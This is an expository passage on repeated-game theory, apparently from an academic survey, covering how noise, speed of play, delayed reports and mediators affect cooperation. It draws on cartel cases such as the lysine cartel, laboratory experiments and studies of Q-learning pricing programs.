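Two signals can approximate the same Brownian motion even though one brings far more evidence as play speeds up. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) study a firm whose customers each buy only once. The public signal in each period is the sum of one or more small events, such as individual sales. As the periods shorten, the events become smaller and more frequent, so their total approaches a Brownian motion.

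When each event has only two possible outcomes, cheating can change the total's drift by a fixed amount per year only if its effect on the odds of each event shrinks as events become more frequent. The evidence each event gives about cheating then falls in proportion to the time between events, so evidence accumulates at a fixed rate. In the standard construction of a Brownian motion from such events, cooperation collapses under fast play, as it does in the Brownian model, no matter how many events each period contains.

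A third outcome can change this. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an honest firm makes a single sale with probability 3/4, and no sale or a double sale with probability 1/8 each. Cheating changes these probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Average sales are the same either way, but each event has a detectability of 1/3, no matter how fast the events come.

With π = 1 and g = 0.5, the firm can earn 0.5 in very fast play if it can change its conduct after every event. If each period combines two events, customers can limit punishment to periods in which both events are failures to sell or both are double sales. Such periods are four times as likely when the firm cheats as when it doesn't, so the payoff rises to 0.83. With five events per period the payoff is 0.98, and it approaches the full-cooperation payoff as the number of events grows.

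Fudenberg and Levine show that an observer cannot always tell from the Brownian limit which case applies, even when cheating makes total sales more variable, as it does in this example. They construct a sequence of games in which the difference in variance disappears in the limit, but slowly enough for the firm to come close to full cooperation. In the Brownian model, the same limiting signal would support no cooperation at all.

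Adding up events can also destroy evidence. Suppose that single sales make up 1 in 21 events under honest play and 3 in 21 after cheating, with the remaining events split equally between no sale and a double sale. If customers judge each event separately, they can punish single sales, and the firm can earn 0.75. If they see only a Brownian total, cheating lowers the total's standard deviation by 5 per cent, which is too little to support any cooperation in fast play. Fudenberg and Levine conjecture that totals of many such events give the same result.

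Itemized records would solve the problem whenever cheating changed the variance at all. If customers could see how often each outcome occurred, rather than just the sum, the firm could approach full cooperation as the number of events per period grew. A firm that publishes only quarterly revenue may be leaving out the details that would make it trustworthy.

### Strategies for an uncertain discount factor

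Partners who interact faster change their δ, and they may not know exactly how patient the others are. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore look for strategies that remain an equilibrium at every δ above some threshold. They call this a Blackwell equilibrium, after David Blackwell, who introduced the idea for decisions by a single person. Because the distribution of signals in a period stays fixed while δ varies, the results apply to partners who get fresh evidence from each move, but not to a market price that carries less information in a shorter period.

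When players see every move, a folk theorem still holds, but players who are unsure of the discount factor δ must use milder punishments. The harshest punishment sometimes requires the other players to randomize between actions with different immediate payoffs, and a later reward must offset the difference. The right reward depends on δ, so players who are unsure of δ can't set it correctly.

A folk theorem also holds with noisy public signals if the players can tell one another's deviations apart whenever they choose pure actions, and if a technical condition is met. Part of the proof has the players discard their history at random. Suppose that some strategies form an equilibrium for any discount factor δ between 0.89 and 0.91. The players toss a public coin after each period and, with probability 0.1, discard the past and start again. Their incentives at δ are then the same as those of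 the original strategies at 0.9δ, so the new strategies form an equilibrium at every δ above about 0.989. Because moving faster raises δ, players who move faster than they expected can keep using the same plan.

The two firms that see only a high or low price lose a little by this standard. If they knew δ exactly, each could secretly cheat at random in about one period in twenty and earn 1.04 instead of 1. Occasional cheating makes the price a clearer signal, because when one firm cheats, the chance of a high price falls from 0.8 to 0.1 if the other cheats too. But this randomizing works only at a particular δ.

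Private signals cause more serious trouble. Suppose each partner in a prisoner's dilemma sees a private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions. If the partners don't randomize, one partner's signal contains no information about what the other has seen or will do next, so whatever continuation is best after a good signal is also best after a bad one. A partner will punish after bad signals and cooperate after good ones only if both choices are equally attractive, which again happens only at particular values of δ. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that permanent defection is the only outcome that survives, however many independent signals the partners collect.

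They acknowledge that exact independence is a special assumption, and the result does not extend to every game. In a version of the hawk–dove game, where each player wants to be aggressive only if the other is not, players can cooperate in every other round. In the rounds between, they act on their private signals so that each is indifferent between the two actions given that round's payoffs alone. Because no later reward is needed to make them indifferent, these strategies work for every δ of at least 18/23, or about 0.78.

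## Delayed reports, batches and mediators

Another remedy for partners whose evidence arrives at a fixed rate is to delay the reports instead of slowing the moves. Pearce and colleagues show that partners who receive their signals late and in batches can cooperate at speeds that would rule out cooperation if the signals were prompt. Someone has to hold the signals back, however, because partners who see them at once gain nothing by promising to disregard them. Rahman's *The Power of Communication* (2014) shows that firms that see every price immediately can still collude if a trade association or another go-between passes confidential messages among them.

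### One threat for a whole batch

In the laboratory judged by its discoveries, a period without a discovery is a failure. If the two researchers choose every 41 days whether to work or shirk, they fail with probability 0.72 when both work and 0.89 when one shirks, so l = 1.25. With π = 1 and g = 0.5, the formula π − g/(l − 1) gives −1, so they cannot cooperate however patient they are.

Suppose the laboratory's director keeps the results secret and announces them only once every T periods. The researchers agree to stop cooperating, with some probability, if all T periods were failures. After any other report they keep cooperating, and the next batch starts afresh.

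Let p be the probability that an honest pair fails in one period. An honest pair fails T times in a row with probability p^T, and a researcher who shirks in one of those periods raises this to l × p^T. If the punishment costs each researcher D, deterring that one lapse requires

(l − 1) × p^T × D = one period's gain from shirking.

The honest pair's expected loss from false alarms is p^T × D, which equals one period's gain divided by l − 1. The researchers lose this amount once per batch, but without the delay they would lose it every period.

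The threat that deters a single lapse also deters longer cheating. Shirking in all ten periods of a batch gains ten times as much as shirking in one, but it adds 33 times as much risk of punishment, because each further lapse multiplies the probability of an unbroken run of failures by l. And since the director keeps the results secret, the researchers never know during a batch whether a discovery has already made them safe. They face the same threat in the last period as in the first. For very patient players, the payoff is therefore

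v = π − (1/T) × g/(l − 1).

| Periods per report, T | Time between reports | Chance that an honest pair fails throughout | Payoff for very patient researchers | Highest workable r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 days | 0.72 | no cooperation | none |
| 2 | 81 days | 0.51 | no cooperation | none |
| 3 | 122 days | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 163 days | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.1 years | 0.035 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
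| 20 | 2.2 years | 0.0012 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

### What the delay costs

For researchers who are less patient, the factor 1/T in the formula becomes (1 − δ)/(1 − δ^T), which is slightly larger because the punishment comes later than the gain. This lowers the payoff only slightly. At r = 0.1, the payoff with ten periods per report is 0.79 instead of 0.80.

The size of the threat matters much more. Twenty failures in a row are so rare that even a certain, permanent breakdown afterwards would deter only researchers with a discount rate below 0.5 per cent a year. At r = 0.1, the longest batch that works is ten periods, and above r = 0.45 no batch works.

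Delayed reports also help the researchers less than slower moves would. If they could change their effort every second but heard of discoveries only once a year, they could earn about 0.74 at r = 0.1, compared with 0.92 if they also moved only once a year. A researcher who moves once a year has to shirk for the whole year or not at all, while one who moves every second can shirk for just a week, which is harder to detect. Still, 0.74 is a large improvement over what they could earn with prompt news, because researchers who move that fast cannot cooperate when they hear of discoveries promptly.

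Punishing players only when every signal in a batch is bad quickly becomes impractical as batches grow. *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) gives an example using a prisoner's dilemma with periods of 0.15 seconds. Each player earns 15 per period from mutual cooperation, 20 from cheating on a cooperating partner and 2 from mutual defection. The public signal is bad with probability 1/4 if both cooperate and 1/2 otherwise. If signals are reported promptly, the players cannot average more than 10 each in any public equilibrium. If signals are reported every 20 periods, or three seconds, punishing only when all 20 are bad would raise this to 14.75, but only if the players expected their match to last more than 1,000 years.

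Evdokimov and Rahman's more practical rule is to punish when more than half of the signals in a batch are bad. Honest players expect a quarter to be bad, so with batches of 20 they trigger a punishment about once in 250 batches. The same calculation gives this rule a payoff of 14.4, and the match needs to last only about 40 seconds on average. The looser rule reduces the payoff very little. It also requires far less patience, because an honest pair has a realistic chance of getting close enough to the limit that one more bad signal would trigger punishment.

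Firms that see only a market price can use batches too. If they changed their output daily but learned the average price only once a year, the best way to cheat would be to overproduce slightly all year, because overproducing heavily on a few days would move the annual average just as much for less profit. The firms would have nearly the same temptation to cheat, and the same evidence of cheating, as firms that move once a year. In the numerical example from the price model, each could earn about 0.122 instead of the static 0.111. In practice, though, firms learn the price whenever they sell something.

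### Why partners cannot simply ignore the news

The firms might agree to judge each other only by the average price over several days, even though they see each day's price. For example, they might start a price war if the average for a pair of days falls two standard deviations below what they expect. If the first day's price is one standard deviation above expectations, a little overproduction on the second day adds less than 1 per cent as much risk of war as it would if the firms did not know the first day's price. If the first day's price is one standard deviation below expectations, it adds about twice as much. The average deterrent is the same as with delayed reports, but the firms know when it is weak and can overproduce then.

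Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain how the agreement breaks down. After the first day, each firm adjusts its output, producing less if a price war is near and more if one has become unlikely. Because it can make this correction later, it has less reason to limit its output on the first day. It also expects its rival to cut back after a bad start, so the rival bears part of the cost of avoiding the war. This makes overproducing on the first day even more attractive.

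The rival's response ruins the agreement. A single owner of both firms would benefit from seeing the price early and being able to react, because it would bear the whole cost of its corrections, whereas two separate owners each try to leave the correction to the other.

With prompt news and three periods per batch, honest researchers in the laboratory would already be safe from punishment by the start of the last period in 49 cases out of 100. After two failures, the threat in the last period would be about twice as strong as necessary. Under secrecy, the researchers have to meet only one condition, averaged over all possible histories, rather than a separate condition for each history as they would with prompt news.

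An outsider therefore has to hold back the reports, and partners must not be able to see them early. Partners who observe each other privately can sometimes create the delay themselves. In Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998), as Rahman recounts, players keep their observations of one another private and report them only at the end of a block. Until then, no player knows how the others have scored them, as long as one player's observations reveal nothing about another's. This doesn't work if everyone watches the same price, because each player already knows what the others have seen.

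### Secret instructions

Rahman's two methods keep the price public but hide what each player has been asked to do. In both, a mediator, which can be any disinterested person or machine, sends the players confidential instructions. The players can disobey, so the instructions have to be ones they want to follow. *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (Rahman, 2014) sets out both methods for the prisoner's dilemma.

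With *secret monitoring*, the mediator tells each player to cooperate in most periods and to defect in a few, chosen at random, and reveals the instructions at the end of each period. This can help the two partners who share their revenue and see only the total, with Brownian noise. Under prompt public news, the best they could do was take turns working, for a payoff of 1.5 each. Suppose the mediator tells each of them to rest in 5 per cent of periods. When only one is told to rest, the revenue is a test of the other. If revenue is high, the resting partner transfers some future payoff to the partner told to work, and if it is low, the transfer goes the other way. If both received the same instruction, there is no transfer.

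A partner told to work never knows whether the other is resting, so he must treat every period as a possible test. A partner told to rest has no reason to work, since that would only raise the revenue and therefore his payment to the other. All the punishments are transfers between the partners, so no value is lost, and each earns about 1.95.

Because tests are rare, each one has to provide the incentives for many untested periods, so the transfers must respond to revenue almost 15 times as strongly as they would if each partner had a separate record. Over a year, the transfers due to luck are then about three times as large, and the partners need a discount rate about ten times lower to keep the resulting loss equally small. If each rested in only 1 per cent of periods, they could earn 1.99, but the discount rate would have to be about 55 times lower.

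Secret monitoring works only if a player's cheating still affects the signal while the other player is defecting. It fails in Evdokimov and Rahman's game, where the signal is equally bad whether one player defects or both do.

### Hidden scores

Rahman proposes *infrequent coordination* for such cases. The mediator still sends secret instructions in every period but reveals them only at the end of a long block. Until then, it keeps a score for each player based on the public signal and the instructions to the other player.

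In a simplified version of the score for Evdokimov and Rahman's game, the mediator tells each player to defect in one period out of ten. When the signal is good, a player gains 2 points if the partner was told to cooperate and loses 27 points if the partner was told to defect. A bad signal doesn't change the score. For a player who cooperates, the gains and losses both average 1.35 points per period and cancel out. Cheating makes good signals rarer when the partner cooperates but not when the partner defects, so the average gain falls to 0.9 while the average loss stays at 1.35. A cheat therefore loses 0.45 points per period on average.

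Both players see each good signal, but neither knows whether it has added 2 points to a player's score or subtracted 27. The average change is zero, so an honest player who has seen a long run of good signals has no more reason to feel safe than before. In Rahman's own construction, the score always moves by the same amount in a random direction, so the signal does not even show how far the score is likely to have moved. At the end of the block, the mediator publishes the scores, and a player whose score is below a cutoff loses some future payoff.

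Like the director's delay, this lets the players use one punishment for many periods. As the players become very patient and the blocks very long, their payoffs approach those of full cooperation, even with Brownian noise and arbitrarily fast moves. However, the method requires great patience. The next table applies Rahman's formulas to a prisoner's dilemma with π = g = b = 1. The drift of the signal is 1 if both players cooperate, −1 if only one does and 0 if neither does, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over a day. The mediator tells each player to defect in a tenth of the periods.

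| Block length | Payoff for very patient players | Highest workable r, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 0.21 | 29 per cent |
| 100 days | 0.70 | 1.7 per cent |
| 400 days | 0.85 | about 0.000001 per cent |

Rahman chose the cutoff because it makes the proof simple, and left open which cutoff would be best. With this one, the players could come close to full cooperation only if they cared almost as much about the distant future as about today. A better cutoff might work for less patient players.

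For firms that watch a market price, the result also depends on the shape of demand. The mediator can build a suitable score only if the effect of one firm's overproduction on the price varies with the other firm's output in the right way. Rahman proves that this holds when price is a negative power of total output and notes that it fails when demand is linear. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example uses linear demand, so hidden scores of this kind do not restore cooperation between its firms.

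Rahman also assumes that a firm cannot cheat by less than some minimum amount. This is reasonable if firms choose output in whole units or pay a fixed cost to adjust it, but without it the scheme cannot deter very small deviations. Half the monopoly profit must also exceed the most a firm could earn when its rival produces the full monopoly output.

Players can sometimes do without a mediator. Each player could choose an action at random, record it in a sealed statement before acting, and open the statement at the end of the block. This works only if each player is indifferent between all the statements they might make, which Rahman finds is possible in some games but not in others. Ordinary conversation can replace a mediator more generally, but the known method needs at least four players.

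### Late news and costly checks

Delays can also be unplanned, and the news may then reach one partner before the other. If the first partner punished at once, this could start a conflict that the other did not understand. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) study *delayed-response strategies* for games with such observation lags. Players using these strategies wait before they act on what they have seen. If, for example, the delay of a report is exponentially distributed with a mean of one day, only about one report in 1,100 is still missing after a week. Waiting that week makes a punishment only 0.2 per cent less severe for partners who discount at 10 per cent a year.

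Waiting solves a coordination problem but does not give the partners better evidence. A player may see good news during the wait, so the partners cannot reuse one punishment as they can when the director keeps information secret.

In other relationships, each partner sees what the other does only by paying for an inspection. If each inspection had a fixed price, inspecting every move would cost 12 times that price a year with monthly moves and 8,760 times with hourly ones. Partners who move fast therefore have to inspect rarely and at random. Suppose an inspection costs as much as a year of cooperation is worth but shows exactly what the partner is doing at that moment. With π = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.1, partners who would end the relationship over any cheating could deter it with an unannounced inspection about once every 19 years, and each would keep about 95% of the value of cooperation.

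Players have little reason to pay for inspections that work. If the threat of inspection always keeps the partner honest, an inspector who knows this would rather save the money. Once the inspections stop, cheating becomes profitable again. In *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring*, Lehrer and Solan analyze fast play under these conditions and find that the folk theorem no longer holds in general. A mediator can ease the problem by occasionally telling a player to cheat and rewarding the partner who reports it, which gives the partner a reason to inspect.

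### How the lysine producers changed their reports

The lysine cartel began with a target price and no information about individual members, the arrangement that is least likely to work according to the theory. At a dinner in Chicago, European executives complained of low prices and blamed the American producer ADM. One of ADM's managers answered that "one can point a lot of fingers" and that they had better look for a solution. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, who recount the scene, say that ADM was overproducing. The members could tell from the price that someone was cheating, but ADM's accusers could not prove that it was ADM.

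The members could have set a new target price and threatened a price war if the price fell below it, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that this would have failed in the same way. The members instead turned to monthly output figures for each company and compensating purchases.

The figures now identified the overseller, and they came in monthly totals rather than as a continuous stream. Because both changes happened at once, the case cannot show how much each contributed. In theory, individual figures are enough on their own at any speed. The monthly totals may still have helped by averaging out some of the noise.

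The new system depended on figures supplied by the companies, and a company that oversold had a reason to understate its sales. Some cartels paid for audits. Rahman quotes a 2001 European Commission decision on amino acids, which describes a producer that reported its citric acid sales to a trade association every month and had Swiss accountants audit the figures every year. But unverified reports may also have some value. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, notes that members of many collusive agreements exchange self-reported sales data to check compliance with agreed market shares.

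Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, give conditions under which unverified messages between firms make a large difference to collusion. Firms in the model can cut prices secretly and see neither their rivals' prices nor their rivals' sales. They can reach nearly perfect collusion if they exchange messages, while without messages every equilibrium falls short of it by a definite margin. The result explains why cartels talk, but it holds for a fixed discount factor, so it does not settle what happens as firms move faster.

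Cartels often have outside help. Rahman cites a review by Marshall and Marx of the 22 major European cartel decisions on industrial products between 2000 and 2005, at least half of which involved a trade association or another third party. This fits the theory that cartels need someone to manage their information, although few of these bodies can have resembled a mediator who issues random secret instructions. The theory also suggests caution about a common defence in antitrust cases, that unpunished cheating proves a cartel was ineffective. Under both of Rahman's methods, members sometimes depart from the collusive output because they are instructed to, and nobody retaliates.

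Cartels have also tried to slow their members' moves. Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount that the American sugar trust set strict rules on the contracts its members could offer customers, which limited how quickly they could respond to new information. The railroad cartel of the 1880s, by contrast, was one of the important cartels that Evdokimov and Rahman say decided not to delay noisy information. It published statistics every week so that members could check on one another. Its members also had figures on individual market shares, and partners gain much less from delay when they can tell from the evidence which of them has cheated.

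## Laboratory experiments with people

Cartels such as the lysine producers' change several things at once when they reorganize, but an experimenter in a laboratory can change only how often people act. When subjects see each other's moves, faster play has raised cooperation a great deal. When signals are noisy, there is less evidence, and the effect of speed is much smaller.

### Faster moves under perfect monitoring

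Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students in Santa Cruz play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted one minute each. Mutual cooperation paid 10 points, and a player who cooperated while the partner defected earned nothing. Defecting against a cooperator paid 14 or 18 and mutual defection paid 4 or 8, which made four versions of the game. Some subjects could switch at any moment and saw the partner's choice at once. Others could change their choice only eight times, and others made a single choice for the whole game. Payoffs accrued at the same rates in every treatment, so only the speed of play differed. The eleven sessions had about ten subjects each, and every subject played 32 games, each with a randomly drawn partner.

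The table gives the median share of the game that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, leaving out the first 12 games.

| Temptation payoff | Payoff from mutual defection | One choice | Eight choices | Switching at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0 | 75% | 93% |
| 18 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 89% |
| 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| All versions | | 0 | 25% | 89% |

In three further sessions, with payoffs of 18 and 4, the number of moves varied from two to 60 a minute. Cooperation was close to zero at two or four moves a minute. It rose almost in a straight line as the periods got shorter, and at 60 moves a minute it was close to the level in the continuous games.

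The partners knew when the minute would end, and the standard theory of games with a fixed end predicts defection throughout at any speed. Friedman and Oprea instead explain their results by how little a cooperator risks. Suppose a player plans to cooperate to the end but to answer any defection after a reaction time that takes up a share τ of the game. If the partner defects first, the player earns nothing instead of the mutual-defection payoff y until the answer comes. The player has also missed the chance to defect first and earn the temptation payoff x instead of 10 for the same length of time. Compared with the best possible reply, the plan therefore loses at most

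(x + y − 10)τ.

With payoffs of 18 and 4, this is 1.5 points, or 7.5 US cents, when the players can move eight times a minute. When they can move once a second, it is one cent. People who don't care about such small sums can cooperate almost to the end.

If the times at which players plan to stop cooperating are spread evenly over the last part of the game, the median cooperation rate should be 1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y). For the same payoffs, this formula gives zero with four moves a minute, 47 per cent with eight, 72 per cent with 15 and 93 per cent with 60. The observed rates were close to these. Friedman and Oprea worked out the formula to fit their first sessions, so the later sessions were a real test of it. They acknowledge that other approximate equilibria would give different predictions.

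Subjects who could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment took a median of 0.62 seconds to retaliate against a defection. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the pair still returned to mutual cooperation in 85 per cent of cases. They could forgive without much risk because each saw exactly what the other was doing.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, studied 240 people in Bologna who could switch actions every 0.16 seconds. They kept the speed the same and varied how long the games lasted and whether the players knew when they would end. In one-minute games with a known end, the median cooperation rate was 91 per cent among subjects with some experience, so Friedman and Oprea's result does not seem limited to their students. Cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end on average in the first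 six of these games, and about 7 seconds before the end in the last five. In experiments with slower, separate moves, by contrast, players usually defect earlier as they gain experience.

Random endings made cooperation harder to learn in short games. When games lasted 20 seconds on average, subjects cooperated 63 per cent of the time if they knew when the game would end and 52 per cent if the ending was random. In theory, cooperation should have been easy even with random endings, since players who took one second to react would need an expected game length of only two seconds to sustain it.

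Bigoni and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. A random game may end before a cooperator has time to respond to a defector. At the observed reaction times, a player who always defected against a conditional cooperator could expect 0.48 points a second in the short random games, but only 0.14 in the short games with a known end. Mutual cooperation earned 1 point a second in both, but subjects took longer in the random games to discover that cooperating earned more.

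### The same test with noisy prices

In *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) ran a laboratory version of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model of firms that watch the price. Two subjects each produced 3 or 4 units. The price was 12 minus their total output, plus a normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. Each subject saw the price but not the other's output. Each subject's expected profit per round was 2 points if both produced 3 units and zero if both produced 4. If only one produced 4, that subject could expect to earn 4 points and the other to lose 1. In the earlier notation, π and g are both 2.

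Each round had a new price, but subjects had to keep the same output for Δ rounds, where Δ was 1, 2 or 3. Evidence therefore arrived at a fixed rate, as in the theory. After each block of Δ rounds, a random draw decided whether the game continued, with probabilities chosen to imitate a discount rate of 10 per cent a round. The 288 subjects took part in eighteen sessions in Tilburg, and each played seven games with different partners.

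Bigoni and colleagues tested the prediction that faster play first helps collusion and then hurts it. They chose parameters so that joint restraint, with both subjects producing 3 units, could be an equilibrium at Δ = 2 but not at Δ = 1 or Δ = 3. At Δ = 3, a subject who cheats profits for too long before the partner can respond, while at Δ = 1 the partner has only a single price from which to judge whether the subject cheated.

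In half of the sessions, subjects could also exchange text messages for two minutes before each game.

| | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the game continues after each block | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Can joint restraint be an equilibrium? | no | yes | no |
| Share of restrained choices without chat | 28% | 24% | 23% |
| Share of restrained choices with chat | 70% | 74% | 66% |
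| Rounds of joint restraint before the first defection, with chat | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

Without chat, the differences between speeds were not statistically significant, and restraint became rarer as subjects gained experience. The results showed neither the strong benefit of speed that Friedman and Oprea had found nor the predicted peak at Δ = 2. This experiment had no treatment without noise, so it can be compared with theirs only indirectly. Their experiment also had different payoffs and a known ending.

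In an earlier version, *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) reported results that seemed more favourable to the theory, from the first 96 subjects, none of whom could chat. Restraint fell with experience at Δ = 1 and Δ = 3 but not at Δ = 2, and they took this as a sign that people gradually learn to behave as the theory predicts. After they added a third session for each speed, restraint declined to very low levels in all three treatments.

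Permanent overproduction is also an equilibrium at Δ = 2, so a failure to collude there does not refute the theory. Bigoni and colleagues introduced the chat because subjects might have been unable to settle on the better equilibrium. The chat nearly tripled restraint, but at every speed, including the two at which the theory predicted that joint restraint would fail.

With chat, restraint peaked modestly at Δ = 2. The raw difference in how long restraint lasted is partly due to luck, because games at Δ = 2 happened to last about 17 rounds on average, against 10 at Δ = 1 and 12 at Δ = 3. Once Bigoni and colleagues control for game length, restraint no longer lasts significantly longer at Δ = 2 than at Δ = 1, but the share of restrained choices is significantly lower at Δ = 1 (by 11 percentage points) and at Δ = 3 (by 13 points) than at Δ = 2. The effect has the predicted shape but is small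 compared with the effect of chat.

### How close the subjects came to the predicted collapse

At Δ = 1, the equilibrium condition for joint restraint narrowly fails. The next table applies the condition from the workshop example to the experiment's prices. It shows the largest gain from cheating that the threat of permanent overproduction could deter. The actual gain was 2 points a round. The last two rows extend the calculation to speeds the experiment did not include.

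| Period length Δ, in rounds | Fall in the average price when one subject cheats, in standard deviations | Largest gain that the threat can deter, in points a round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

All three treatments lie near the top of the hump, and the steep fall begins at speeds ten or a hundred times higher. A point was worth 12.5 euro cents, so a reluctance to cheat worth about one cent a round at Δ = 1, or one and a half cents at Δ = 3, would have been enough to make joint restraint an equilibrium. With incentives so similar, even subjects who behaved as the theory assumes, except for a slight dislike of breaking promises, would have cooperated at all three speeds.

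A sharper test would be hard to run because an average game at Δ = 0.1 and the same discount rate would require about 100 decisions. Subjects could expect to make about 70 decisions over the whole session at Δ = 1 but only 27 at Δ = 3, so they had unequal chances to learn. Seven games may also have been too few, since random endings slowed learning even over 23 games in the 2015 experiment by Bigoni and colleagues.

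The small number of choices creates another problem for the prediction that collusion fails, which holds for joint restraint but not for every kind of cooperation open to the subjects. The payoffs are the same as those of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's two revenue-sharing partners, who can cooperate in fast play by taking turns. Two subjects could do the same. One would produce 3 units while the other produced 4, and after a low price the subject producing 3 would have to keep doing so for longer. Because there are only two output levels, the subject producing 4 cannot push the price down any further, so the subjects don't need to work out which of them caused a low price. By the condition for transfers, patient enough subjects could each earn close to 1.5 points a round, even at Δ = 1.

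### Cutoffs, promises and leniency

In theory, subjects at Δ = 2 should stop cooperating for good when the average price over two rounds falls below a cutoff between 4.76 and 5.06, compared with an expected price of 6 when both restrain output. The subjects' behaviour was qualitatively similar. Without chat, those who had restrained output were more likely to stop after a low price, and those who had overproduced did not return to restraint after a high one. These are average tendencies, so they don't show that individual subjects used a sharp cutoff. With chat, subjects still reacted to low prices but returned to restraint more often.

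Preliminary estimates in *Flexibility and Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2013) suggest that many subjects never tried to cooperate. In estimates that allowed for 20 strategies, unconditional defection was the most common when subjects could not chat. When they could chat, lenient strategies, which do not punish a first bad signal, were particularly frequent at Δ = 1.

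The messages support the same conclusion. Bigoni and colleagues had two assistants classify all 504 conversations. Subjects asked for or promised leniency in 18.5 per cent of them at Δ = 1, 9.5 per cent at Δ = 2 and 4.8 per cent at Δ = 3. One wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". Talk of leniency was associated with longer cooperation at Δ = 1 and Δ = 2 but not at Δ = 3. So at least some subjects understood that reacting quickly to a noisy price could ruin their agreement.

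Experiments that vary noise but not speed also find more cooperation than the theory allows. *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) found that subjects earned less as signals became noisier. They earned less than the best equilibrium payoff when there was little noise, but more than it when there was a lot. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) found that subjects cooperated under both public and private noise, and used more lenient strategies than when they could see each other's moves.

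Leniency explains only part of the gap. It reduces false alarms but also makes cheating safer. A purely self-interested partner would exploit that, so cooperation can survive on lenient terms only if something else keeps subjects from cheating. Leniency also doesn't explain why subjects with chat restrained output in 66 per cent of their choices at Δ = 3, where the obstacle was the long-lasting reward for cheating rather than the noise. Reluctance to break an agreement fits the results at all three speeds better. Agreements and explicit promises were associated with longer cooperation in every treatment, but subjects chose what to write, so those who made promises may simply have been more cooperative.

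A brief search found no experiments since 2020 that vary noise and speed together. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) study a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noisy public signals, but they focus on signals whose correlation depends on what both players do. Bigoni and colleagues proposed two follow-ups. One would keep the speed of moves fixed and vary how often information arrives. The other would replace the noisy price with sudden events and test whether fast moves harm cooperation more when the events are good news than when they are bad news.

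## Evidence from pricing, trading and language-model agents

A person in a laboratory makes a few dozen decisions in a session, but two programs can play each other millions of times. Researchers have used such programs to test whether software designed only to maximize profit learns to cooperate. Most of these tests are set in markets, where cooperation means high prices.

High prices alone are weak evidence for the theory, which concerns players who cooperate because cheating would be punished. Prices can also stay high because pricing programs learn badly or because one seller reacts faster than another. In those cases, noise and speed may have quite different effects from those the theory predicts.

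### Programs that learn to fight price wars

The best-known early studies, from 2020 and 2021, use Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every action in every situation it can distinguish. It takes the action with the highest estimate except when it experiments, which it does often at first and less over time. After each period, it moves its estimate for the chosen action partway towards the result. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that such programs learn to charge high prices when they observe each other's prices. They punish a price cut for a limited time and then gradually return to cooperation.

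*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), by the same team, tests two Q-learning programs in a version of Green and Porter's market, where noise in the price obscures the rival's output. Each program chooses an output between 70 and 105 and observes only the previous period's price. The price equals total output subtracted from either 290 or 310, with equal probability. In the static equilibrium each firm produces 100 and earns 10,000, while under full collusion each produces 75 and earns 11,250. The discount factor is 0.95 throughout.

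The table shows how much of the gain from full collusion the programs captured once their behaviour had settled, averaged over 1,000 runs. In the last column, demand takes five levels between 250 and 350, and the programs have a wider choice of outputs.

| What the programs observe | Constant demand | Two demand levels | Five demand levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' outputs | 84% | 80% | 84% |
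| Only the price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

Random demand makes learning harder even for programs that observe all outputs. After allowing for this, Calzolari and colleagues estimate the loss from imperfect monitoring at 8.9 percentage points with two demand levels. The same calculation gives about twice that loss with five levels.

To test whether threats were keeping output low, the researchers forced one program to overproduce for a single period. Its rival responded by raising output, and both returned to low output over the following periods. The programs also fought price wars after weak demand, when neither program had cheated. They remembered only one period, so they could not count how long a war had lasted and instead based their output on the last price. The lower that price was, the more they produced, but they always left room for the price to recover a little, so each round of punishment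 was milder than the one before.

These programs had learned to punish in the theory's sense, including after false alarms. Collusion also persisted with more firms, yielding 73 per cent of the full gain with three firms and 67 per cent with four.

### How fast these programs were moving

Dividing all prices and quantities by 300 turns this market into Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example for firms that watch the price, with a static profit of 0.111 and a collusive profit of 0.125. With two demand levels, the price noise has a standard deviation of 0.033 per period, close to the example's 0.03 over a year, so the programs in effect moved about once a year. At that speed, firms in the theory can keep roughly four fifths of the collusive gain, and the programs kept 76 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, because the demand shocks have a different shape and the programs discount each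 period less, but the result does not conflict with the prediction that collusion fails at high speed.

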